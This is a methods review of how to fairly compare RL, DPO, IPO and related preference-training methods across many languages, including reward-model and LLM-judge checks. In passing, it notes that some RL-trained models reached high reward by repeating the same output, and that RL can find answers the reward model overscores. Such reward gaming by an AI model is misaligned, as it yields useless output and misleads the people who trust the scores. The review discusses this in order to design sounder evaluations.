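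Filters can change the mix of languages in the training data without anyone noticing. Many teams drop pairs whose two answers score almost the same. If the reward model separates Swahili answers less clearly than English ones, this filter removes a larger share of the Swahili pairs, and DPO trains on a larger share of English than RL, which uses every prompt. A length limit can also underrepresent languages that need more tokens for the same text. Counting prompts, pairs and tokens for each language in each arm after all filtering helps catch these imbalances.

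### Compute, tuning and the choice of checkpoint

Online RL spends much of its time generating text. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, reports 2.8 GPU-hours for an RL run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.33 for a DPO run. Offline methods can also involve generation that a count of training steps would leave out. For *RRHF*, sampling the answers took four to six hours on eight GPUs, or 32 to 48 GPU-hours.

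A comparison can reasonably give every arm the same prompts and report the compute each one used, or give every arm the same number of GPU-hours. With equal GPU-hours, DPO could train on perhaps eight times as many pairs as in Li's run. Few languages have that many pairs, so equal prompts are more practical for a multilingual comparison. The reported compute should include generation, labelling, reward model training and, for best-of-n, the extra answers generated once the model is in use.

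Tuning can matter more than any of this. Gorbatovski and colleagues added a beta parameter to ASFT, a simpler relative of ORPO, and tuned it, which raised ASFT's win rate on a summarization task by 43.4 points. In many comparisons, a carefully tuned new method will beat an untuned baseline even when the baseline is the better method.

Extra trials also raise the best score by luck. Suppose every setting of a method is equally good and scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of two points. The best of three trials will be about 1.7 points above the true average, and the best of twelve about 3.3. Two identical methods would seem to differ by 1.6 points if one got three trials and the other got twelve. To avoid this, the team should give each method the same number of trials, and choose settings on one set of prompts and report results on another.

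An equal number of trials isn't enough if the ranges suit some methods better than others. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) swept three values for each of three settings per algorithm, choosing the settings after consulting the methods' authors. The best learning rate was usually the lowest in the sweep, so a still lower one might have helped some algorithms more than others. When the best value falls at the edge of a range, the team should extend the range and give every arm the same number of additional trials.

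Choosing a checkpoint within a run is another form of tuning. The released *Rufus-Air*, for example, is iteration 29 of its RL run. An RL arm that may use the best of 30 checkpoints has an unfair advantage over a DPO arm that must use its last one. Each run should save the same number of checkpoints, and the team should fix the selection rule in advance, such as the highest average score across all languages from a judge other than the reward model. Choosing a different checkpoint for each language would overstate every arm's performance, since a deployed model normally has one set of weights for all its users.

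### Seeds

A seed sets the random choices in a run, such as the order of the data and the responses the model samples. Repeating a run with new seeds shows how much the result depends on those choices, provided the seeds take effect. In Li's study, DPO at 1.5B at first scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds, because the component that shuffled the training data always used seed 0. After Li fixed the bug, three new runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%. At 3B, two DPO runs that differed only in their seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

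If two seeds give identical training losses, the seed is not affecting training. Seeds should also affect the same things in each arm. A new seed in online RL produces new responses, so arms that learn from a fixed pool of the model's own samples should get a new pool for each seed. Otherwise RL will look less stable than DPO just because its responses change between seeds and DPO's don't.

### Why beta cannot be matched

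Setting beta to 0.1 in every arm does not make the runs comparable, because beta weights the KL penalty in RLHF, scales the log-ratio margin in DPO and sets the target margin in IPO. Best-of-n has no beta. Even DPO and RLHF have the same best policy at the same beta only if the reward model's scores are on the scale that best fits the DPO pairs.

No fixed factor converts the best beta for DPO into the best beta for IPO either. In the sweeps by Gorbatovski and colleagues, the best beta for DPO was ten times the best one for IPO on summarization (0.05 against 0.005), three times for an 8B model on general instructions (0.003 against 0.001), and twice for a 7B model on mathematics (0.1 against 0.05).

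Results at a single beta can mislead even within one method. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) trained policies by RL with different weights (beta) on the KL penalty. At the largest of three model sizes, the reward fell from 2.56 to 0.76 as the weight rose from 0.01 to 0.3. At the smallest size, a weight of 0.05 gave a reward of 1.50, while 0.025 gave 0.04. A team that used one weight for all sizes would have reached conclusions that depended on which weight it chose.

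KL divergence, unlike beta, has the same definition for every method, so it can serve as a common axis. The procedure has four steps:

1. Train each method at several values of beta, or run best-of-n at several values of n.
2. Sample responses from each resulting policy to held-out prompts in each language, at temperature 1 and without restricting the choice of tokens.
3. For each response, calculate log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x), and average the results within each language. For best-of-n, use the limit log n − (n − 1)/n instead.
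4. Plot quality, as measured by a separate judge, against this average, with one chart per language.

If one method's curve is above another's, it gains more quality at the same KL divergence. If the curves coincide, any gap between two runs comes from their different KL divergences. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a 2022 Anthropic study in which reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. On such a curve, a run that stops at 9 nats shows 1.5 times the gain of a run that stops at 4, even if the same algorithm produced both.

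Best-of-n covers only the left end of the chart because reaching a KL divergence of 10 nats would take about 60,000 samples per prompt. RL and the direct methods can reach that divergence with an ordinary training run.

Comparing methods at equal KL divergence is not always fair. The divergence adds up over tokens, so a policy that writes longer answers tends to have a higher divergence. A model that used to reply to Swahili questions in English must also move a long way from its reference to reply in Swahili, and that distance is part of the improvement. The team should therefore report both the curves and each method's score at the setting that worked best on the validation prompts.

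### Three controlled studies in English

The first well-known comparisons were between PPO and DPO. According to Spangher and colleagues, the Tulu series (latest instalment 2024) found PPO slightly ahead of DPO on several benchmarks, and *Back to Basics* (2024) found that REINFORCE and RLOO could outperform PPO. These studies covered few algorithms and, in Spangher and colleagues' view, tuned them too little. Three later studies are more useful here because they include IPO and keep more of the training the same.

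Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight direct methods, all trained on fixed preference pairs from one SFT checkpoint per setting. For most methods they swept at least six betas and four learning rates, although they used only three learning rates for DPO and IPO on the Llama models. The whole project took about 651 GPU-days. After tuning, most of the advantages that earlier papers had claimed over DPO disappeared. DPO and IPO ended up close together in every setting:

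| Task | Model | Measure | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | Llama 3.2 3B | Win rate against reference summaries | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| General instructions | Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 11.4% | 11.2% |
| General instructions | Llama 3.1 8B | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length | 26.8% | 28.2% |
| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 7B | Average accuracy | 30.2% | 30.0% |
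| Mathematics | Qwen 2.5 14B | Average accuracy | 32.8% | 32.3% |

The largest gap, 1.4 points in favour of IPO at 8B, is not very robust. It shrank to 0.9 points when averaged over the three best settings of each method, with standard deviations of 0.7 for DPO and 1.0 for IPO. On MT-Bench, a second benchmark with a different judge, DPO scored higher than IPO, 5.31 to 5.22.

One possible reason for the similarity is that IPO's target margin, its main difference from DPO, has little effect at these settings. IPO's best beta for the 8B model, 0.001, gives a target margin of 500 nats. If training has widened a pair's margin to 50 nats, IPO's gradient with respect to the margin is still 90% of its initial size, and DPO's, at its best beta of 0.003, is still about 93%. These figures are calculated from the loss functions and would not apply to runs with a much larger beta.

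The study did find one difference between groups of methods. DPO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO (a relative of DPO without a reference model) use only the gap between the chosen and the rejected response, while the other four methods score each response separately. On the 8B model, the four gap-based methods averaged 5.1 points more on AlpacaEval 2 than the others. A permutation test gave p = 0.014, the lowest value possible with eight methods in two groups of four. The authors warn that their conclusions may not carry over to online training, which they did not test.

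Li's preprint covers about 240 runs on Qwen 2.5 models and includes online RL. The preference pairs came from the models' own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in English. The test measured accuracy on new problems from the same set.

| Model size | SFT | DPO | IPO | Online RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 34.0% | 34.0% | 34.5% | 32.5% |
| 1.5B | 54.4% | 49.1% | 52.2% | 58.0% |
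| 7B | 76.4% | 83.9% | 81.4% | Not run |

IPO led DPO by 3.1 points at 1.5B and trailed by 2.5 at 7B. In a separate experiment at 1.5B, Li compared vanilla DPO with 19 variants, using five seeds each, and none was significantly better after correction for the number of tests. IPO was 2.6 points ahead, but given the spread between seeds, it would have needed a lead of about six points to be statistically significant. The experiment can't rule out a useful gain from IPO or several other variants.

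The results are also limited because all the training data were mathematics, and on MATH, a harder benchmark, the 19-point spread between five of the methods at 1.5B shrank to half a point. Li tested one model family and left each method at its default settings, with beta at 0.1 for both DPO and IPO. SFT used correct reference solutions while the preference methods used the models' own attempts, so the gap between SFT and DPO reflects both the method and the data. The seed bug was found only after the main runs. Li repeated runs at 1.5B and 3B, but the 7B results effectively come from single seeds. In the experiment with the variants, 12 of the 20 methods ended all five runs with identical losses, and it is unclear why their accuracies still varied.

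Part of DPO's 2.5-point lead over IPO at 7B reflects formatting, because the main score counts an answer only if it appears in the required format. A more lenient count reduces the lead to 1.9 points. A multilingual test that marks down correct answers for being in the wrong language has a similar problem, so it helps to report language choice and correctness separately.

Spangher and colleagues come closest to the four-way comparison, since they tested RL, DPO, IPO and rejection-sampling fine-tuning in one framework. They compared seventeen algorithms on summarization and on helpful and harmless dialogue, in more than 3,500 runs with a two-billion-parameter Gemma model. They ran DPO online, which removes one of its usual differences from RL. The leading group did not include PPO. It consisted of IPO, DPO, REINFORCE with a baseline, best-of-n fine-tuning and GRPO, which, like RLOO, compares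 several answers to the same prompt.

Their evaluation could not rank the methods within that group. It measured each model's win rate against the SFT model on 200 prompts, and the judge was right about 70% of the time. If the judge's errors were random, a true gap of ten points between two methods would appear as four, which is less than the standard error of about five points with this sample size. Some models also reached high rewards by repeating the same output, so the reward curves can't rank the methods either.

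All three studies suggest that DPO and IPO perform about equally well in English when they share a starting point and similar data, at least on models of up to 14 billion parameters. The evidence on RL is weaker. Li's RL arm beat DPO by nine points at 1.5 billion parameters, but it generated new answers throughout training, used about eight times as much compute and had no KL penalty.

### A design for twelve languages

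Suppose a team wants to compare the methods in twelve languages, with 2,000 training prompts in each. Every run should train one model on all 24,000 prompts, because that is how the team would deploy it. Separate models for each language would multiply the number of runs by twelve. The design has six trained arms and two untrained ones:

| Arm | Responses used for training | Tuning trials | Final runs |
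|---|---|---|---|
| RL with RLOO | New samples throughout training | 12 | 3 |
| DPO, off-policy | Pairs written by another model | 12 | 3 |
| DPO, own samples | Best and worst of 8 from the SFT checkpoint | 12 | 3 |
| IPO, off-policy | Same pairs as off-policy DPO | 12 | 3 |
| IPO, own samples | Same pairs as own-sample DPO | 12 | 3 |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning | Best of the same 8 | 12 | 3 |
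| SFT checkpoint | None | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-n | None | 0 | 0 |

The comparison needs 72 tuning trials and 18 final runs, 90 in all. For RL, DPO and IPO, the twelve trials can cover four betas at three learning rates each. The best run at each beta also gives a point on the chart of quality against KL divergence. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can use three learning rates with one to four passes over the data.

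Four comparisons between trained arms change only one thing. Two compare DPO with IPO on the same pairs, so only the loss differs. The other two compare arms that use the same loss, DPO or IPO, but differ in the source of the responses. Best-of-n measures how much the reward model can improve answers in each language before any training. If it does no better than the SFT checkpoint in some language, the reward model is probably the problem there. RL differs from own-sample DPO in both the algorithm and the continual supply of new samples. Separating those effects would take an online DPO arm and 15 more runs.

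Eight answers to each of 24,000 prompts make a pool of 192,000 responses. Three arms share one pool for tuning and a new one for each of the three final seeds, or 768,000 responses in all. An RL run that writes four answers per prompt and goes through the prompts twice also generates 192,000 responses, but each of the 15 RL runs must generate its own, for a total of 2.9 million. Based on the GPU time Li measured for 1.5B models, the 15 RL runs would take about 42 GPU-hours and the other 75 runs about 27, not counting the time to generate the pools. Longer answers and larger models would raise both GPU-hour figures.

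On a small budget, off-policy IPO should be the first arm to drop. That reduces the total to 75 runs and still allows a direct comparison of DPO and IPO in the own-sample arms. Halving the tuning trials in every arm then reduces the total to 45. If that is still too many, dropping IPO altogether leaves 36, and the English results suggest that this loses little. The two untrained arms should stay because they take almost no compute.

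Cutting languages saves evaluation work but few training runs. Moving to a smaller model saves more, but Li's results suggest that the ranking may change with size. Training only small added weights (LoRA) instead of the whole model is a safer saving if every arm does it. In Li's 3B runs, using LoRA instead of full training made little difference to DPO or SFT. The three seeds should be cut last, because two DPO runs in that study differed by four points when only the seed changed.

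## Building the data and checking the reward model in each language

The twelve-language design relies on one reward model to label pairs, select samples and score RL responses in every language. If that model can't distinguish good Swahili answers from bad ones, all six trained arms learn from wrong labels. The team has to choose the languages, find a source of pairs and test the reward model before training any of the arms.

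### Choosing the languages

How hard a language is depends on the model, so the team should measure difficulty on its own SFT checkpoint. It can have the checkpoint answer 200 everyday prompts in each candidate language, then count how many replies are in the wrong language, how many refuse a harmless request, and how many a native speaker finds correct and easy to read. The final set should include some languages the checkpoint handles well, some it handles moderately well and some it handles poorly.

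Script and language family matter too. *CROCO* (Zhang, Basirat and Elliott, 2026) tested DPO on models' own samples in fourteen European languages, all in Latin script, and cautions that the results may not hold for other scripts or more distant languages. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, covers 23 languages from eight families, written in eight scripts.

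Suppose the team trains on English, Spanish, Russian, Hindi, Bengali, Arabic, Turkish, Indonesian, Vietnamese, Chinese, Korean and Swahili. It could hold three more languages out of preference training. Zulu shares a family and script with Swahili. Urdu is very close to Hindi but uses an Arabic-based script. Georgian shares neither script nor family with any of the twelve. If a method helps in Zulu and Urdu but not in Georgian, its effect may depend on having a closely related language in the training data. But one language of each kind is weak evidence, because the checkpoint may have started out worse at Georgian. Two of each kind, matched for the checkpoint's starting skill, would be better.

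Zhang and colleagues held out Norwegian, Portuguese and Swedish for one of their tests. All three have close relatives among the training languages. The held-out languages were also probably in the model's pretraining data, so "unseen" means only that the preference data didn't include them.

### Where the pairs come from

Open preference datasets contain little non-English data. *When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) used a language model to annotate five widely used DPO datasets. Most were 96–99% English. The exception, TuluDPO, was about 12% non-English (roughly 33,000 of its 273,000 pairs), mainly French and German. A team that needs Swahili or Bengali pairs will probably have to create them.

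Native speakers can judge whether an answer sounds natural and suits local conditions, which translated labels cannot capture. HelpSteer3, a dataset of such human labels, covers 12 natural languages, according to *MR3*, a study of multilingual reward models (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025). The drawbacks are cost and the small number of annotators. If one person labels all the Swahili pairs and another labels all the Turkish ones, a difference between the languages may only reflect a difference between the two annotators. Having a second person label a tenth of the pairs in each language gives some idea of how large this effect is.

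Translating English pairs is much cheaper, and it gives every language the same content. But the translated pairs keep their original labels, which may no longer be correct. For example, if an English answer was chosen because its code worked, the code may break when the translator changes the variable names.

Paul, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation*, tried to solve this problem for Hindi. They instructed Llama 3.1 405B to translate the prose but leave code, links, formulas and tables alone. It translated each prompt or response as a whole so that the sentences would fit together. They compared these translations with Google Cloud Translation's by fine-tuning a four-billion-parameter model on 200,000 English examples plus varying amounts of Hindi.

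After SFT on 20,000 to 100,000 Hindi examples, selective translation scored higher than Google's translations in all 20 comparisons (four tests at five data sizes). With the full 200,000 unfiltered examples, Google's translations did better on three of the four tests. When the team ran SFT followed by DPO, once with filtered data and once without, each translator won three of the eight comparisons and two were ties. The results show the consistent advantage the paper claims for selective translation only in SFT on the smaller sets, and they are inconclusive for preference training.

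A second language model graded each translation from 1 to 5 on fluency, accuracy, idiom, terminology and format, and the team kept only those with full marks. Together with a check that prompt and response still matched, this removed about half the data, which saves training time. Filtering did not clearly improve the model, however. Most scores changed little, and accuracy at following instructions fell by 1.6 points with selective translation and 3.2 with Google's.

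About 5% of the examples contained unsafe material. Paul and colleagues sent all of it to Google's translator because language models often refuse to translate harmful text, so the unsafe examples in the selectively translated set have a different translation style from the rest. A model could learn to refuse requests that sound like Google's Hindi rather than harmful requests. The study did not measure this, but a team can avoid the problem by sending a similar number of safe examples through the same translator.

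Translation also preserves mistakes in the original labels. Djuhera and colleagues scored both answers in every pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five datasets, the model scored the chosen answer higher in only 70–80% of pairs. Some of the disagreements will be the reward model's errors and others are near ties, so the true rate of label errors is probably lower than 20–30%. Even so, it makes sense to check the labels in English before paying to translate the pairs into eleven languages.

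The remaining option is to have a model write several answers in the target language and a reward model rank them, as Zhang and colleagues did. This avoids translated answers, but every label depends on the reward model, and weak answers limit the preference pairs as they limit rejection sampling.

Mixing these sources within a pair can also let a model fit the labels by recognizing translated text. Suppose each pair compares an answer written directly in Swahili with one translated from English, and the direct answer wins 90% of the time. The model can then fit 90% of the labels without learning anything about storing maize. Recognizing translated text has some use, because users do prefer natural Swahili, but the team would be wrong to report it as better advice.

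The simplest remedy is to take both answers in a pair from the same source. If that isn't possible, the team can keep equal numbers of mixed pairs won by each source, so the source no longer predicts the label. The same check applies to the answer's language. When Zhang and colleagues built pairs across seven languages, they confirmed that each language appeared about as often among the chosen answers as among the rejected ones. Otherwise the labels might have mostly reflected whether an answer was in English.

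### Keeping prompts, languages and a judge out of training

Translated data makes it easy to leak test prompts into training. Suppose a team translates 2,000 English prompts into eleven other languages, shuffles all 24,000 and holds out 10% for testing. On average, about ten of the other eleven versions of each test prompt will be in the training set. Even with only two languages, about 90% of test prompts would have their other version in the training set.

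If the same prompt appears in the training set in Turkish and in the test set in Swahili, a model that learned a good answer in Turkish may be able to repeat its content in Swahili, so the test would partly measure memory. This leak could also distort the comparison between methods, because those that train repeatedly on a fixed set of answers may benefit from it more than RL does.

The remedy is to split the data by source prompt before translating anything:

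1. Give every source prompt an ID, and give near-duplicates the same ID.
2. Assign each ID to training, validation or testing.
3. Translate the prompts, then collect and label responses separately within each part.
4. Check that no ID appears in more than one part.

Prompts that native speakers wrote also need IDs. Translating them into English just for this check makes near-duplicates in other languages easier to find.

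Datasets with different names can share prompts. TuluDPO includes many prompts from UltraFeedback, so training on TuluDPO and testing on a Swahili translation of UltraFeedback creates the same leak. Benchmarks can also become training data. Anugraha and colleagues used prompts from M-RewardBench to train a language model with DPO. They removed overlaps with their own tests, but M-RewardBench can no longer serve as a held-out test for that model. M-RewardBench's chat prompts come from AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, so anyone testing the model on those two benchmarks should check for overlap first.

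The held-out languages must stay out of tuning as well as training. If the team chooses a learning rate or a checkpoint by the model's score in Zulu, Zulu is no longer a fair test of transfer.

The judge also has to be a model that took no part in training, so it can't be the reward model, the model that filtered the translations, or a close relative of either. In the Hindi study, the same Llama-based model filtered the translations and later graded the trained models' fluency. It gave higher grades to models trained on translations by another Llama model. Those translations may well be more fluent, but a shared preference for Llama's style could produce the same result. Zhang and colleagues used two judges, a Mistral model and a Qwen model, but their reward model was also based on Qwen. Using two judges helps only if both are competent in the language, and the Mistral model scored much lower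 than the Qwen model on M-RewardBench.

### What M-RewardBench measures

M-RewardBench measures how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, so guessing scores 50%. Gureja and colleagues translated about 2,870 English pairs into each of the 23 languages with Google Translate. Human reviewers then checked the translations, and the team removed prompts with several errors or with ideas specific to English. The pairs cover chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

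The drop from English to other languages depended heavily on the type of reward model. Generative models, which write out a judgement, scored about 3% lower on average than on the English original. Classifiers, which output a number and are the type normally used in RL, lost more than 8%, as did models that derive a reward from DPO training.

| Reward model | Type | Average | Lowest language | Highest language |
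|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Generative | 83.5% | Persian, 81.9% | French, 85.2% |
| URM Llama 3.1 8B | Classifier | 76.2% | Hebrew, 64.0% | Spanish, 79.8% |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | Classifier | 70.5% | Greek, 60.5% | Portuguese, 75.5% |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | Derived from DPO | 68.1% | Persian, 57.5% | German, 73.6% |

An average over languages can hide a serious weakness. URM averages 76.2%, but in Hebrew it picks the wrong answer more than a third of the time. Its score fell most in ordinary chat, where it was 20.8 points lower than in English, compared with a drop of only 1.6 points for GPT-4 Turbo.

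Newer models score higher. Zhang and colleagues measured 88.2% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a classifier, and 90.8% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which they used as a judge. Gureja and colleagues had reported 83.5% for the much older GPT-4 Turbo. Skywork's preference data were entirely in English, but its base model is multilingual. Skywork scored between 90.2% and 91.3% in the six European languages that Zhang and colleagues list, which implies an average of about 87.3% in the other 17.

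These scores may overstate how well a reward model will work in training. All the general pairs were originally written in English. The published per-language results include no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so they offer no direct evidence about Swahili. The two answers in a benchmark pair may also differ more clearly than two samples from the same checkpoint. High accuracy on one benchmark also doesn't guarantee similar accuracy on other data. The largest model of Anugraha and colleagues scored 89.2% on M-RewardBench but 74.1% on IndoPref, a set of Indonesian pairs, possibly because IndoPref has harder pairs or less consistent labels.

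### Testing the reward model in each language

The most direct test uses pairs of answers from the team's own SFT checkpoint, labeled by native speakers. With 400 pairs in a language, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of about four points, and a reward model that only guesses will usually score between 45% and 55%.

The reward model's accuracy matters because its labeling errors end up in the training data. With 88% accuracy, it would mislabel about 240 of 2,000 Swahili pairs; with 55% accuracy, it would mislabel about 900.

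A cheaper check needs no labels. The team gives the reward model the same pair in English and in Swahili and counts how often it makes the same choice. Gureja and colleagues measured this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

If the model makes the same choice in 85% of pairs, and chance alone would produce 50%, kappa is 0.7. No model in the study was fully consistent. Gemma 2 9B was more accurate than Llama 3 70B but less consistent across languages. Low consistency can reveal a problem, but high consistency doesn't show that a reward model is fit for use in a language, because it can be consistently wrong.

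Safety needs its own test, which measures how often the reward model scores a safe answer to a harmful request above an unsafe one. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Bodo, a language of north-eastern India. The researchers translated a request for help with hotwiring cars, along with one safe and one unsafe answer, and scored both answers with a reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B. The safe answer scored higher in English and Hindi, but in Bodo it scored −3.64 and the unsafe answer scored −2.45. A method trained on those Bodo scores would learn to prefer the unsafe answer.

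The problem also appeared across a translated set of safety preferences, where the same reward model was right 54% of the time in Bodo, 48% in Manipuri and 44% in Santali. It did better in Odia, at 63%. The translations had been checked manually, but some of the errors may still come from them.

A reward model that always prefers refusals would do very well on such a test, so the team should add harmless requests where a useful answer should score higher than a refusal. It should also compare the size of the score gaps across languages, since they affect how strongly beta constrains the policy.

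Agreement with native speakers has a ceiling below 100%, because speakers disagree with each other. Suppose two people label the same 200 pairs and agree on 70%. If each of them independently matches the majority view with probability p, then

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.70

which gives p ≈ 0.82. Even a reward model that always matched the majority view would agree with either person only about 82% of the time. A score of 75% would then be fairly good. If the two speakers agree only about half the time, the labels can't show whether the reward model is good or bad, and the instructions to annotators need work first.

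Speakers should also be asked which of two answers they prefer. Anugraha and colleagues recruited 20 native speakers of 12 languages to rate the reasoning their reward model wrote in those languages. The reasoning scored 2.78 out of 3 for factual correctness, against 2.06 for the base model's. This is good evidence that the reasoning improved, but the study did not ask the speakers to choose between answers.

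### How far English-trained reward models transfer

*Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu and colleagues, 2024) and *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (Hong and colleagues, 2025) found that a reward model trained on English preferences can work well in other languages. Ghosal and colleagues point out that both studies tested mainly well-resourced languages.

More recent scores are evidence of transfer within that range. On M-RewardBench, a 14-billion-parameter reward model trained only on English data scored 88.1%, and the version that Anugraha and colleagues trained on 72 languages scored 89.2%. Multilingual training helped more at four billion parameters, raising the score from 84.6% to 87.6%. Larger models may already handle these languages well enough that multilingual training adds less.

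The failures occurred in Bodo, Santali, Manipuri and, less severely, Odia, most likely because a reward model can apply English preferences only in languages its base model understands. But the studies also used different reward models. Ghosal and colleagues tested an older Skywork model built on Llama 3.1, as well as a smaller model from another developer, while Zhang and colleagues used a newer Skywork model built on Qwen3. Neither study tested the newer model in Bodo or Santali, so it might do better there.

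Zhang and colleagues also compared the scores their reward model gave in seven languages. The averages differed by at most 0.9 points, while scores within a language had a standard deviation of about 6. The scores were therefore on a similar scale across languages, but a model that assigned scores at random could produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how well the model ranked answers in each language.

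### What to do when a language fails

The team should set a pass mark before it sees the results. For example, it could require that the lower end of the margin of error be above 65% and that the model separately pass on safety. The exact figure is a judgement, but if the team chooses it afterwards, it will be tempted to pick one that keeps a language it wants in the study.

If the reward model fails in a language, the problem may be the test. Gureja and colleagues found that reward models scored higher when the translations were better, so a native speaker should correct about 100 of the test pairs and the team should rerun the test on them. If the score stays low, the next step is to try other reward models. A generative one may be more reliable in that language, though it costs more to run. Anugraha and colleagues got their best results when the model's instructions and reasoning were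 in English, even when the answers were in another language.

Examples in the prompt can also help. Ghosal and colleagues trained a search system to find pairs of good and bad answers in better-resourced Indian languages, such as Hindi and Bengali, and placed them before the answer to be scored. Across three datasets, four languages and two reward models, accuracy rose from 44–63% to 58–78%. In Santali, it rose from 44% to 68% on the safety set. These gains are large, but the reward models still mislabel about a fifth to two fifths of the pairs. The method also needs some answers in the target language that are labelled good or bad, and they didn't test whether it leads to better-trained language models.

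If the team can afford a few thousand native labels, it could fine-tune the reward model on them and repeat the test with new prompts. Otherwise, it could label the English pairs with the reward model and then translate them. This works for DPO and IPO, but RL needs scores for new Swahili answers. Translating each of those into English for scoring might make the RL arm workable, but bad Swahili could then score well if the translation reads well.

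If nothing works, the team should remove the language from the preference data in every arm and keep it as another held-out language. Removing it only from RL would leave the arms with different training data. The best-of-n arm should return one ordinary sample in that language, because choosing among samples would require the same unreliable scores.

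## Measuring helpfulness across languages

Helpfulness can't be checked against a single correct answer, because a question like the one about stored maize has many good answers. People find it easier to choose between two answers than to score each one, so most studies compare answers in pairs, usually with a language model as the judge.

### Pairwise judging step by step

A comparison between two models works like this:

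1. Both models answer the same held-out prompts, with the same sampling temperature and length limit.
2. The judge reads each prompt with the two answers, labelled only A and B.
3. It chooses A, B or a tie.
4. The team counts wins, losses and ties in each language.

A limit on answer length can favour some languages, because it cuts off more answers in languages that need more tokens for the same text. Dang and colleagues stopped every answer at 512 tokens. The team should count how many answers reach the limit in each language.

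The SFT checkpoint is the obvious opponent, because every arm started from it and a win means training helped. A fixed outside model makes results easier to compare between studies, but it should be about as strong as the arms. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, EuroLLM-9B scored only 10–17% against the larger Gemma 3 12B before preference training. Against an opponent that strong, a better answer will often still lose, so a real gain may barely change the score.

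Comparing every arm with every other tests the methods against each other directly, but eight arms make 28 pairings before counting seeds. A cheaper plan is to compare each of the 18 final runs and best-of-n with the SFT checkpoint, then compare the four pairs of arms that differ in only one respect, once per seed. With 500 prompts in each of twelve languages and both answer orders, these 31 pairings require 372,000 verdicts from the judge. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for this kind of evaluation, reports prices of $0.25 to $4.16 per thousand English verdicts, so the total would be between about $90 and $1,550. Languages that need more tokens would cost more.

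Judges are sensitive to the order of the answers. Shuffling the order stops this from systematically favouring one model. Showing every pair in both orders requires twice as many judgements, but it also reveals how often the verdict changes with the order, and the team can count those cases as ties. Anugraha and colleagues did neither, and always put the opponent's answer first to save computation. The opponent, GPT-4.1 mini, was also the judge. Their trained models all had the same disadvantage, so comparisons among them are less affected than the win rates themselves.

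### Ties and length

Suppose a trained model and the SFT checkpoint answer 100 Swahili questions. The judge prefers the trained model 45 times and the checkpoint 30 times, and calls the other 25 ties. The trained model's win rate is 45%, which is below half even though it won more comparisons than it lost. Its net win rate, wins minus losses, is +15 points. Zhang and colleagues count a tie as half a win, which gives 57.5% here. Their measure contains the same information as the net win rate, because it always equals 50 plus half the net win rate.

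A model can win fewer than half of its comparisons and still win more often than it loses. One of Dang and colleagues' DPO models won 47.0% of comparisons with its starting model, averaged over 23 languages, and lost 37.1%, for a net win rate (wins minus losses) of +9.9. The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. In English, their DPO model trained only on English won 52.0% and lost 33.5%, while the one trained on five languages won 50.5% and lost 28.5%. The English-only model has the higher win rate, but the five-language model has the higher net win rate, +22.0 against +18.5.

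Papers should also report ties for each language. A judge that is weak in Swahili may call many ties, which pulls the net win rate towards zero regardless of how good the answers are.

Judges also tend to prefer longer answers. Length control estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. A simple version fits this formula to the judge's verdicts:

P(win) = σ(a + b · d)

Here d is the difference in length between the two answers, b measures how strongly the judge's verdicts follow length, and σ(a) is the length-controlled win rate. If a = 0.1, b = 0.5 and the trained model's answers are usually about one unit longer, it wins about 65% of comparisons, but its length-controlled win rate is 52%. The team should fit b separately in each language, since length may affect a judge's verdicts more in languages where the judge is less proficient.

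Adjusting win rates for length can also discount real improvements. An answer that tells a farmer to dry her grain, raise the sacks and check them is longer and better than one that only tells her to dry it. If one model's answers are almost always longer, the adjusted win rate is also extrapolated from very few pairs of equal length. It is safest to report both the raw and adjusted win rates, along with the average length of each model's answers.

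*Parameter-Efficient Adaptation of Large Language Models to a Low-Resource Agglutinative Language* (2026) gives a reason not to rely on the uncontrolled figure alone. The study adapted models to Bashkir, a Turkic language of Russia. Judges who compared answers in pairs, without length control, ranked the models in the opposite order from native speakers, while judges who scored answers one at a time ranked them in the same order as the speakers. The paper does not establish the cause, so length control might not have fixed the ranking.

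### How far to trust the judge

The judge must be separate from the reward model, because RL can try many thousands of new answers and find ones that the reward model scores too highly. DPO trains on only a fixed set of pairs, and best-of-n chooses from only a few samples per prompt. Judges also tend to favour their own writing, so the judge shouldn't be one of the models being compared.

Even a neutral judge can distort comparisons between languages if it is more accurate in some than in others. Suppose a method's true net win rate is +20 points in both Spanish and Swahili, with no ties. The judge is right 90% of the time in Spanish and 60% in Swahili, and its errors are random. The measured net win rates will be +16 and +4, so the method will seem to help Swahili speakers much less.

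To test whether LLM judges treat languages alike, Fu and Liu (2025), in *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave five models the same answers in different languages, 25 in all. They measured consistency with Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, and treated each language as a rater. They report an average of about 0.3, but the figures in their main table average 0.24 for yes/no verdicts and 0.17 for grades from 1 to 5.

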